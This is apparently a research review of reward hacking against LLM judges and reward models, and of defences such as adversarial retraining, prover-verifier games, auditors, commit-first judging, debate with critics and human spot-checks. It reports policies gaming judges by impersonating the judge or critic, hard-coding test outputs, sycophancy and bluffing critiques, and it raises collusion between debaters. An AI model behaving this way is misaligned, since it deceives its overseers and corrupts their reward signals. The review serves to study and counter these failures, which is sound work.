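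Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because two judges can both score an answer highly and still give it different scores. Suppose λ is 10. An answer with scores of 4 and 2 earns 4 − 10 × 2 = −16, while an answer with scores of 1 and −2 earns 1 − 10 × (−2) = 21. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the first judge scores slightly above average and the second scores very low.

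A filter then discards the weaker attacks. An answer stays only if the first judge scored it above that average and its value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary answers. If those values are normally distributed, about one ordinary answer in 40 passes the second test. The team paired each surviving attack with an ordinary answer that the first judge had scored above average, and marked the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and retrained the judge from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Adding more pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

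The label "bad" is inferred from the second judge's very low score. To check it, four annotators compared 50 pairs for each method of attack. They agreed that the attacking answer was worse in every pair aimed at Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. They agreed in 83 and 79 per cent of the pairs aimed at two of Nvidia's Nemotron reward models, so roughly a fifth of those pairs could have taught a judge to prefer the wrong answer.

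The inference can go wrong in two ways. The second judge may give a low score to a good but unusual answer, and the first judge then learns to do the same. Or both judges may overrate the same bad answer, a limit that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The objective makes this second problem worse, because if both judges give a flawed argument a score of 2, the attacker earns 2 − 20 = −18 and learns not to write arguments like it. Two judges trained on ratings from people who missed the flaw in the speed-camera argument would probably both overrate it, so the search would move away from the error that is most important to find.

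### What retraining has achieved

Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against the hardened judge and found that training could run two to three times as long before the policies began exploiting it. In one experiment, a larger reward model served as the measure of true quality. In another, two LLM judges and a reward model scored answers to 128 prompts kept out of training. No people rated the policies. In the first experiment, peak quality rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality fell later and less. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

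Adv-RM measures success with its own method of attack, and a judge that resists one attack may still fail against another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how far resistance carries over, using reward models and the models that search engines use to rank passages, both of which score texts. For most attacks on a reward model, they took a response that a benchmark marks as worse and edited it for up to 512 steps, or until it outscored the better one. The gold standard is the benchmark's labels, plus the reasonable assumption that scrambling a bad response doesn't improve it. For the last row of the table, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the better response and counted any rise in its score as a successful attack.

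| Attack | Ordinary judge | Trained against typos | Trained against inserted sentences | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and shuffled words | 93% | 67% | 85% | 63% |
| Swaps chosen using the judge's own gradients | 95% | 88% | 92% | 65% |
| Natural-looking word swaps | 99% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack helped less against the others. Combined training did best overall, but natural-looking word swaps still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The average number of edits they needed rose from 49 to 83. Of the four attacks, these swaps seem closest to what a policy might write, because another language model proposes replacements that fit the context.

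Even so, the combined training made some difference to the policies. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, preferred the policy trained against a hardened reward model in 46 per cent of comparisons and the policy trained against the ordinary one in 40 to 43 per cent, depending on the strength of the drift penalty. The policies trained against hardened reward models also drifted less from the starting model.

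A harsher test uses exploits from an actual training run, on a task with no answer key. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to reply to patients in counselling conversations, using a reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. By the end of training, about 60 per cent of replies opened with "Okay", and many ended in a question offering two options. The team collected replies with such habits and paired each with a reply to the same patient that had none. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model.

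The new judge failed in much the same way. The policy's results on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, rose and then fell while the judge's score kept climbing. Most of the exploits were new. Retraining had barely changed the judge's accuracy on ordinary test pairs, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, so that test did not indicate how either judge would perform when used in training. The experiment covered only one round of retraining, and the choice of data may have limited it. Every reply marked as better also had to rank in the top quarter by the old judge's score, so the new data preserved whatever other mistaken preferences the old judge had.

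### Prover–verifier games

A developer who knows the right answers doesn't have to guess which attacks are bad. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, built a version of the loop around grade-school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the *verifier*, estimates whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the *prover*, is rewarded for writing solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays the "sneaky" role.

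Each round starts with a new verifier, which trains on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The provers then train against it. Ideally, the helpful prover ends up writing only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every incorrect solution from any prover. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome of this kind exactly when such a verifier and prover exist. The proof allows the prover to be any function, so it does not guarantee this result for real networks.

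In practice, the sneaky prover needed more training in each round to fool the verifier. The team also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. From the second round on, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three for the 8,000 steps the team ran them. Attackers could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fifth round. But in the main game, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. If so, a policy that judges its own answers, as in the self-play experiment on school mathematics, is an especially easy judge to fool.

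The game was also meant to keep solutions readable. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate when training rewarded only correct answers, but over the rounds of the game they became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. The sneaky solutions that still got through contained subtler errors, such as a sentence of the problem turned into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of these in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. Making a verifier harder to fool may therefore leave errors that people also find harder to spot.

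The game made the prover's solutions more readable but less accurate. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check, keeping the same final answer. In their experiments with smaller models, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for their version of the original game. The sneaky model again needed longer to succeed in the second round. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

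This all depends on the answer key, which can expose a wrong solution even if every available judge would accept it. Adv-RM needs no key, but it cannot find errors that all the judges would miss. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest that readability learned on problems with known answers might carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

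### Withholding the reward

Another option is to leave the judge unchanged and stop rewarding answers that seem to exploit it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against a fixed reward model. The *hacker* is trained to write answers that score highly and avoid detection. The *auditor* estimates the probability that an answer is genuine, using the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes to produce a score) rather than the text.

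The auditor needs examples of exploitation to learn from, and again no person labels them. The method starts with a pair of answers that people have ranked and measures how the activations change from the worse answer to the better one. It treats a hacker's answer as an exploit if that answer scores well above the better one and its activations differ from the worse answer's in a direction other than that change.

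Once trained, the auditor stays fixed, and an ordinary policy trains on the reward

R × A^γ

where A is the auditor's probability that the answer is genuine and γ sets how severe the discount is. In one test, answers that the reward model scored almost equally got an average A of 0.89 if they were genuine and 0.21 if they were exploits. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value keeps 79 per cent of its reward and an answer at the second keeps 4 per cent.

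Beigi and colleagues compared this with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on the hacker's answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. *Sycophancy* here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and *gaming* means passing visible tests by a trick, such as hard-coding the expected output.

| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
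| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Judge retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward discounted by the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The gold standard for sycophancy was a benchmark with known answers. For coding, it was GPT-4's classification of which programs had gamed the tests. With the auditor, the policy passed 38.4 per cent of hidden tests, compared with 37.1 per cent under the ordinary reward, so the auditor did not make it less useful at coding.

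Retraining on the same examples achieved 64 to 85 per cent of the auditor's improvement, depending on the task, so much of the benefit came from having a good attacker, although Beigi and colleagues stress the auditor's lead over retraining. The auditor also transferred poorly between code and the other two tasks. When trained on one and tested on the other, it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 55 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

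The method also can't correct mistakes in the human preferences it starts from, as Beigi and colleagues note. If raters preferred arguments like the speed-camera one, writing more of them would move the activations in the approved direction, and the auditor would have no basis for flagging them.

Baldo and colleagues update their penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may describe one habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every new answer for the listed habits, and each one found lowers the reward by half a point. In counselling, the final policy scored 3.80 on MindEval, compared with 3.37 after training on the reward model alone. The large model that wrote the penalties also graded this benchmark, which could have biased the result in the method's favour, but a grader from another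 developer ranked the two policies the same way. The penalties also helped in creative writing, where without them almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The method can penalise a fault only after it appears in the policy's answers, and it finds habits more easily than isolated errors, because a penalty requires evidence from answers to at least two different prompts.

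### Committing to an answer first

The other way to make a judge resist is to change its procedure, which needs no retraining. Zhou tried this in the self-play experiment on school mathematics, where the judge accepted about nine wrong answers in ten by the end. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer when uncertain helped only a little, and it still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers.

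Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer while it worked. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2 per cent on a set of 128 questions. A Llama judge that followed the same procedure accepted 3.5 per cent of wrong answers. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. On the full test set, it accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of right ones, before and after self-play.

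The strict version also worked as a reward. Zhou repeated the self-play with it three times, and the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, so its true false-positive rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, as it had with the ordinary judge, so the new reward prevented the inflation without improving the policy's mathematics. With a Gemma policy, none of the three runs showed inflation. This is only modest evidence on its own, because two of the five runs with the ordinary judge had shown none either, but the false-positive rate also stayed near 0.5 per cent in all three Gemma runs.

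Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge's independence from the policy's answer, but having more room to reason may explain part of it. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems without seeing the policy's answer could reason first and write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256.

### Why the judge's own errors set a limit

A short argument shows why the procedure works. Let S be the judge's own answer and a the policy's. The judge accepts only if S = a. If a is wrong, S can match it only by being wrong as well, so

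FPR = P(S = a, given that a is wrong) ≤ P(S is wrong, given that a is wrong)

The right-hand side is the judge's error rate on the questions that the policy got wrong. If the judge solves each problem without reading the policy's solution, a more persuasive solution can't raise this rate. Zhou's judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, which puts the limit at about 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower because the judge must make the same mistake as the policy, not just any mistake.

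The limit can also be used to test whether a judge's verdicts are independent of the answer it is shown. When the judge was told to solve the problem first, its false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times what its own errors could explain, so the answer it was shown must have affected its verdicts.

The choice of questions matters because a good policy mostly fails on hard problems, where the judge fails too. In a set of 1,000 questions, the judge might get 70 wrong. The policy might get 100 wrong, including those 70, on which it gives the same wrong answers as the judge. The judge would then accept 70 of the policy's 100 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 70 per cent. But only 70 of all 1,000 answers would be both wrong and accepted. However much the policy is trained, that share can't exceed the judge's overall error rate of 7 per cent, so the judge can't overstate the policy's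 accuracy by more than 7 points.

Committing to its own solution first gives a weak judge little protection, and Zhou's programming test shows that it can even do harm. When the 1.7-billion-parameter judge had to do this, the gap between the share of chosen programs it accepted and the share that worked grew from 59 to 64 percentage points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap shrank from 38 to 23 points.

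### Arguments without a final answer

That 23-point gap is far larger than the near-zero gap in mathematics, and the judge's weaker programming is probably only part of the reason. Whole-number answers can be compared directly, but two correct programs can look entirely different, so the judge in the programming test sketched its own method and then still had to decide whether the policy's program was right. That decision is another judgement about a text in front of it, which the limit does not cover.

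Most arguments resemble mathematics less than programs do. A judge could commit to "yes" or "no" on whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and accept only essays that reach the same conclusion. But with only two possible answers, a judge that chose the wrong one would accept every essay that made the same mistake. Many such questions also have no agreed answer against which to measure the judge's error rate.

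An argument can be unsound even when its conclusion is correct. A judge that had committed to the view that speed cameras reduce crashes would accept the argument about the twenty junctions despite its flaw, because the conclusion matched that view.

Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead. Before reading the speed-camera argument, for example, it might write that any good case must compare the junctions with similar ones that had no cameras. That requirement would have caught the flaw, but the judge would have to come up with it unprompted. With a less clear-cut requirement, a persuasive text could still mislead the judge about whether the argument met it.

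## The view that an opponent must argue back

A judge that misses a flaw by itself may still recognise it once someone points it out. A team at Google DeepMind built a training method on this idea. Every policy that the team trained directly on an LLM judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. This fits Brown-Cohen and Kenton's hypothesis that any fixed source of reward fails under strong enough optimisation. To prevent this, the team added a *critic*, a model rewarded for convincing the judge that the policy's answer is wrong.

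Panels and hardened judges usually stay fixed while a policy trains against them, but the critic keeps learning. If the policy finds a trick that works on the judge, the critic can increase its own reward by exposing it, and the trick should then stop raising the policy's reward.

The critic doesn't have to be honest for this to work. Here are some invented scores that a judge might give to two answers to the same question:

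| Answer | No critique | After a critique of a real flaw | After a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | – | 0.4 |
| Wrong but plausible | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Without a critic, the wrong answer scores higher. A critic that tries to lower each answer's score as far as possible will invent a flaw in the right answer and point out the real flaw in the wrong one. The right answer then scores 0.4 and the wrong one 0.3, so training favours the right answer even though the critique of it was false. Adding the critic changes the policy's objective from maximising J(a), the score of answer a, to maximising min over c of J(a, c), the answer's score after the most damaging critique c.

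Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whatever the facts. But the method requires real flaws to lower an answer's score more than bluffs do. If a bluff could reduce any answer's score to zero, right and wrong answers would get the same score and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

### How the training works

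In the team's main experiment, from August 2026, one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both the solver and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen throughout. The questions resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
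2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight votes that go its way, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

About half of each training batch trains the model as a solver, and the other half trains it as a critic. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the debate, since the critic's sole purpose was to make the reward more accurate.

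The team chose a weak judge because it expects developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the questions kept out of training. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton track how well the judge is doing with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness:

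MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 75 answers out of 100 are right. A judge that accepts 71 of them and 15 of the 25 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.43. If training then leads it to accept 23 of the wrong ones, its MCC drops to 0.05, but its accuracy falls only from 81 to 73 per cent. When most answers are right, a judge can stay fairly accurate even after it has almost stopped catching mistakes.

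### A peak that lasts

The team compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge scored solutions without a critic. In the other, a program rewarded solutions that matched the known answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

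Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The gain was only 2 percentage points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. Brown-Cohen and Kenton put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but they note this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. With the judge alone, accuracy declined after the peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and stayed there for many steps. Since the developer can't tell from the rising reward when to stop training, a method that reaches 72.6 per cent and then declines is much less useful than its peak suggests.

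The comparison isn't quite even, though. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore changed more slowly at each step, which could explain part of the delay before any decline.

The solutions give more direct evidence that the critic made a difference. When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The solver also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When training included a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not impersonate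 the judge or the critic.

Tricks like these spread easily because they don't depend on the question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also trained policies on a fifth of the questions. Training with rewards from known answers carried over poorly to new questions, as one would expect with too few examples, but training with rewards from the judge carried over better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a mathematical skill helps with some questions, whereas a policy may be able to exploit a weakness in the judge on all of them. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a policy's behaviour on every question.

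### Weakening the judge

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The policy trained against this judge alone exploited it sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, training against the weakened judge gave nearly the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with a critic but no rebuttal.

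A rebuttal did not help the normal judge, perhaps because one critique already kept its verdicts stable. The weakened judge with a rebuttal had a lower MCC than the normal judge with only a critique, but its MCC fell at about the same rate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton infer from this that how quickly a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a worse judge also slowed learning.

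Several other ideas failed. When the judge was asked to pick the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit it faster, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. When the solver was asked to write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, its performance peaked lower and fell more steeply. Debates did no better than the judge alone if they could end in a draw or if the critic was not also being trained. The team concludes that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

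Reward also overrode instructions in one test, where the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver did so at first, sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but training soon brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. Solving the problem was presumably an easier way to win votes than defending a mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to change than one that had only been told to.

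### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic is a policy trained against the same fixed judge, so the argument about fixed sources of reward applies to it too. The team's default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way under a prompt that told it simply to attack. Some of its objections were fair, such as pointing out a step the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about wording, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

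With the weakened judge, the solver's opponent mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. The solver also learned to use capitals and accusations when it had a turn to reply.

Length was the most serious problem. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew until it won on almost every question, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its reply to the solution, while the solver has to write a solution that will hold up against any critique. The team solved the problem by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

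Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. This considerably weakens their case that a fixed judge needs an opponent to protect it, because the opponent itself needed a restriction, which the team found by trial and error on questions where it could measure accuracy. The restriction is a limit of 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

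Another experiment from about the same time did not have such a tight limit. It trained the open-weight Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When the critic had two turns, it first called the solution correct, then denounced it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers.

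The solver's accuracy nevertheless kept rising, and with the Llama judge it ended above what the judge alone had achieved. The invented scores above suggest that this can happen because a solver learns from the differences between its answers' scores, so harsh verdicts do little damage as long as wrong answers score lower than right ones. But the result comes from a single random seed, and a developer could not count on it, because DeepMind's solver got worse when its critic won nearly every time.

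Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that the Qwen experiment went wrong partly because the starting model had already nearly mastered the questions, so the researchers limited how long it could reason. That can't be the whole explanation, since their own critic also learned to overwhelm the judge when it had no word limit and harder questions.

A more basic difficulty is that a critic may correctly identify an answer as wrong and still fail to persuade the judge. The DeepMind team tested this by training only the critic, guided by the known answers. The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for labelling them correctly, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

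### When a critique improves the verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how a judge uses a critique before any training. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic could agree with the solution. They compared this judge with one that saw only the solver's defence of its own work.

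They measured verdicts by macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. They also reviewed the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the solution for itself. The table gives the results for five pairs of models:

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, solver only | Judge checked, with critic |
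|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. The models in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough to make the critic helpful.

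Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers that the judge rejected stayed roughly the same. For training, reducing false positives is the more valuable improvement. The size of the gain depends on the prompt, and for the first pair it dropped from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions.

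Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. In a later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues add a test on mathematics and describe the condition more simply, as a level of capability the judge must reach.

Whether the judge checks objections probably matters even more in training. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a solution, so its disagreement was informative. DeepMind's trained critic objected to nearly everything, so a judge would have learned nothing about the answer from the fact that it disagreed. To learn anything, the judge would have had to test the content of the objection.

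In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, and people and weaker models chose between two statements before and after reading its arguments. People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent, which is still not far above guessing. A single advocate produced no improvement. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85 to 79, a fall just short of statistical significance. On this evidence, people would be the better choice of judge if they were fast enough.

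### Whether the critic has to learn

DeepMind's claim that the critic must train alongside the solver matters because prompting a fixed critic would be simpler and cheaper. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested the claim in 2026, using best-of-N selection instead of training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This came to more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every combination. The group could then calculate what would happen if the solver picked the best of up to 20 solutions and the critic picked the most damaging of 10 critiques.

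On programming problems, selecting solutions on the judge's score alone raised that score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged in the pairs where the critic helped. On programming and logic, the debate helped more than giving the solver an equal amount of extra text to think in, but on proofs it helped less.

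Using the most damaging of 10 critiques was barely more effective than using an ordinary one. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mostly when the judge's scores were averaged over them. Any ensemble gives this benefit, so it doesn't require an adversary.

This seems to contradict DeepMind's finding that a frozen critic was no improvement on the judge alone. The most likely explanation is a difference in optimisation pressure. Picking the best of 20 solutions may not push a solver far enough to find a fixed critic's weaknesses, whereas thousands of training updates might. Arcadia Alignment also raises this possibility, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

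One of its examples shows how a critique can succeed without being correct. The task was to write a program that computes the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. The solver guessed a formula that happened to fit the one worked example in the question. A weak critique tried small cases and found no error, leaving the judge 59 per cent confident in the program. A stronger critique claimed that, for a network of a starting point and two neighbours, the formula gives 6 when the right answer is 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

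The formula is indeed wrong in that case, but the right answer is 5. The first step always reaches one neighbour, and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The judge reached the correct verdict by trusting a miscalculation, and another miscalculation, stated just as confidently, might have led it to reject a working program.

Mistaken verdicts can do lasting harm to what debaters learn. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theory mostly assumed that debaters know how the judge will rule. In their model, the debaters must learn this from the verdicts, one question at a time, without seeing the true answers. For any number d above 1, the researchers construct a problem on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, every learner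 makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. With d = 10, a judge that errs on one question in a hundred could leave the debaters wrong on roughly one in ten.

Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn, but that two cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters choose their arguments jointly to get as much information as possible from each verdict, while opponents choose theirs to win. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real tasks resemble them.

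Debate gives an accurate reward only if both sides try their hardest to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. Their set-up uses the same model as solver and critic. It relies on starting with a model that does not collude, and on a reward that gives one side any vote the other gives up.

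## The view that people must keep checking the judge

Once a policy has learned to fool a judge, the judge keeps giving it high scores, so a developer can't tell from the scores that training has gone wrong. Panels and critics share this weakness because their verdicts also come from models. On this view, people therefore have to check random samples at intervals during training.

A few checks are enough to reveal that a judge has failed badly. In the self-play experiment on school mathematics, the judge ended up accepting 94 per cent of answers, when only about 20 per cent were right according to a hidden answer check. Roughly four in five accepted answers were therefore wrong. A person who worked through five of them would almost certainly have found an error, since the chance that all five were right is about 1 in 2,500.

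People have caught less obvious failures in the same way. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in an LLM judge's prompt. When most of the examples showed an answer being accepted, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one set of questions and 19.5 points above it on another. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would have mistaken this rise for an improvement in the model being judged. An equal surplus of rejected examples had no such effect.

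### How many answers to check

Suppose people review 100 accepted answers, drawn at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding none is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when e is 0.0295. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. For a sample of n answers with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so with 300 answers it would be about 1 per cent.

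Estimating an error rate takes more checks than ruling out a high one. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of checks. To measure a 5 per cent error rate to within 3 points, a developer needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95/0.03², or about 200 checks. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 1,800. These numbers hardly depend on how many answers the policy has written, so 200 checks give about the same precision for a million answers as for ten thousand.

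Small samples often miss a trick while it is still rare. If 1 answer in 100 contains it, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and training may have made it common by the next check. Small samples also make it hard to measure the judge's false-positive rate, because that rate depends only on wrong answers. If the policy is right 90 per cent of the time, 100 random checks turn up only about 10 wrong answers.

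All of this assumes that the checkers are right. If they miss half the errors, a true error rate of 5 per cent looks like 2.5 per cent, and finding no errors in a sample of 100 answers rules out only true rates above about 6 per cent. Checking more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias. A developer could tolerate a constant miss rate, because the reported rate would still rise when errors did. The danger is that the miss rate grows during training and hides the rise. Suppose 10 per cent of answers are wrong at first and checkers miss 30 per cent of the errors, and later 17.5 per cent are wrong and they miss 60 per cent. They would report an error rate of 7 per cent both times.

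### Correcting the judge's average

A judge can mark every answer and people can mark only a few, so it makes sense to combine the two. The usual method is *prediction-powered inference*, which takes the judge's average and subtracts the average error that people find in it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for verdicts that count as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject":

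accuracy ≈ (judge's average on all answers) − (average of judge's verdict minus human verdict on the checked answers)

For example, a judge accepts 80 per cent of 10,000 answers, and people check 200 of the 10,000. In that sample, the judge accepted 36 answers that people rejected and rejected 4 that people accepted. On balance it accepted 32 too many, or 16 per cent of the 200, so the corrected accuracy is 80 − 16 = 64 per cent.

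The margin of error comes mostly from the small human sample. The variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

where p is the judge's acceptance rate on n answers, m is the number of checked answers, d is the share of those on which judge and people disagree (here 0.20), and b is the judge's average error (0.16). The result is a margin of 5.8 points. Throwing away the judge's verdicts and using the 200 human ones alone would give 6.7 points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but a judge this unreliable adds little information.

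Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

effective labels = m/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

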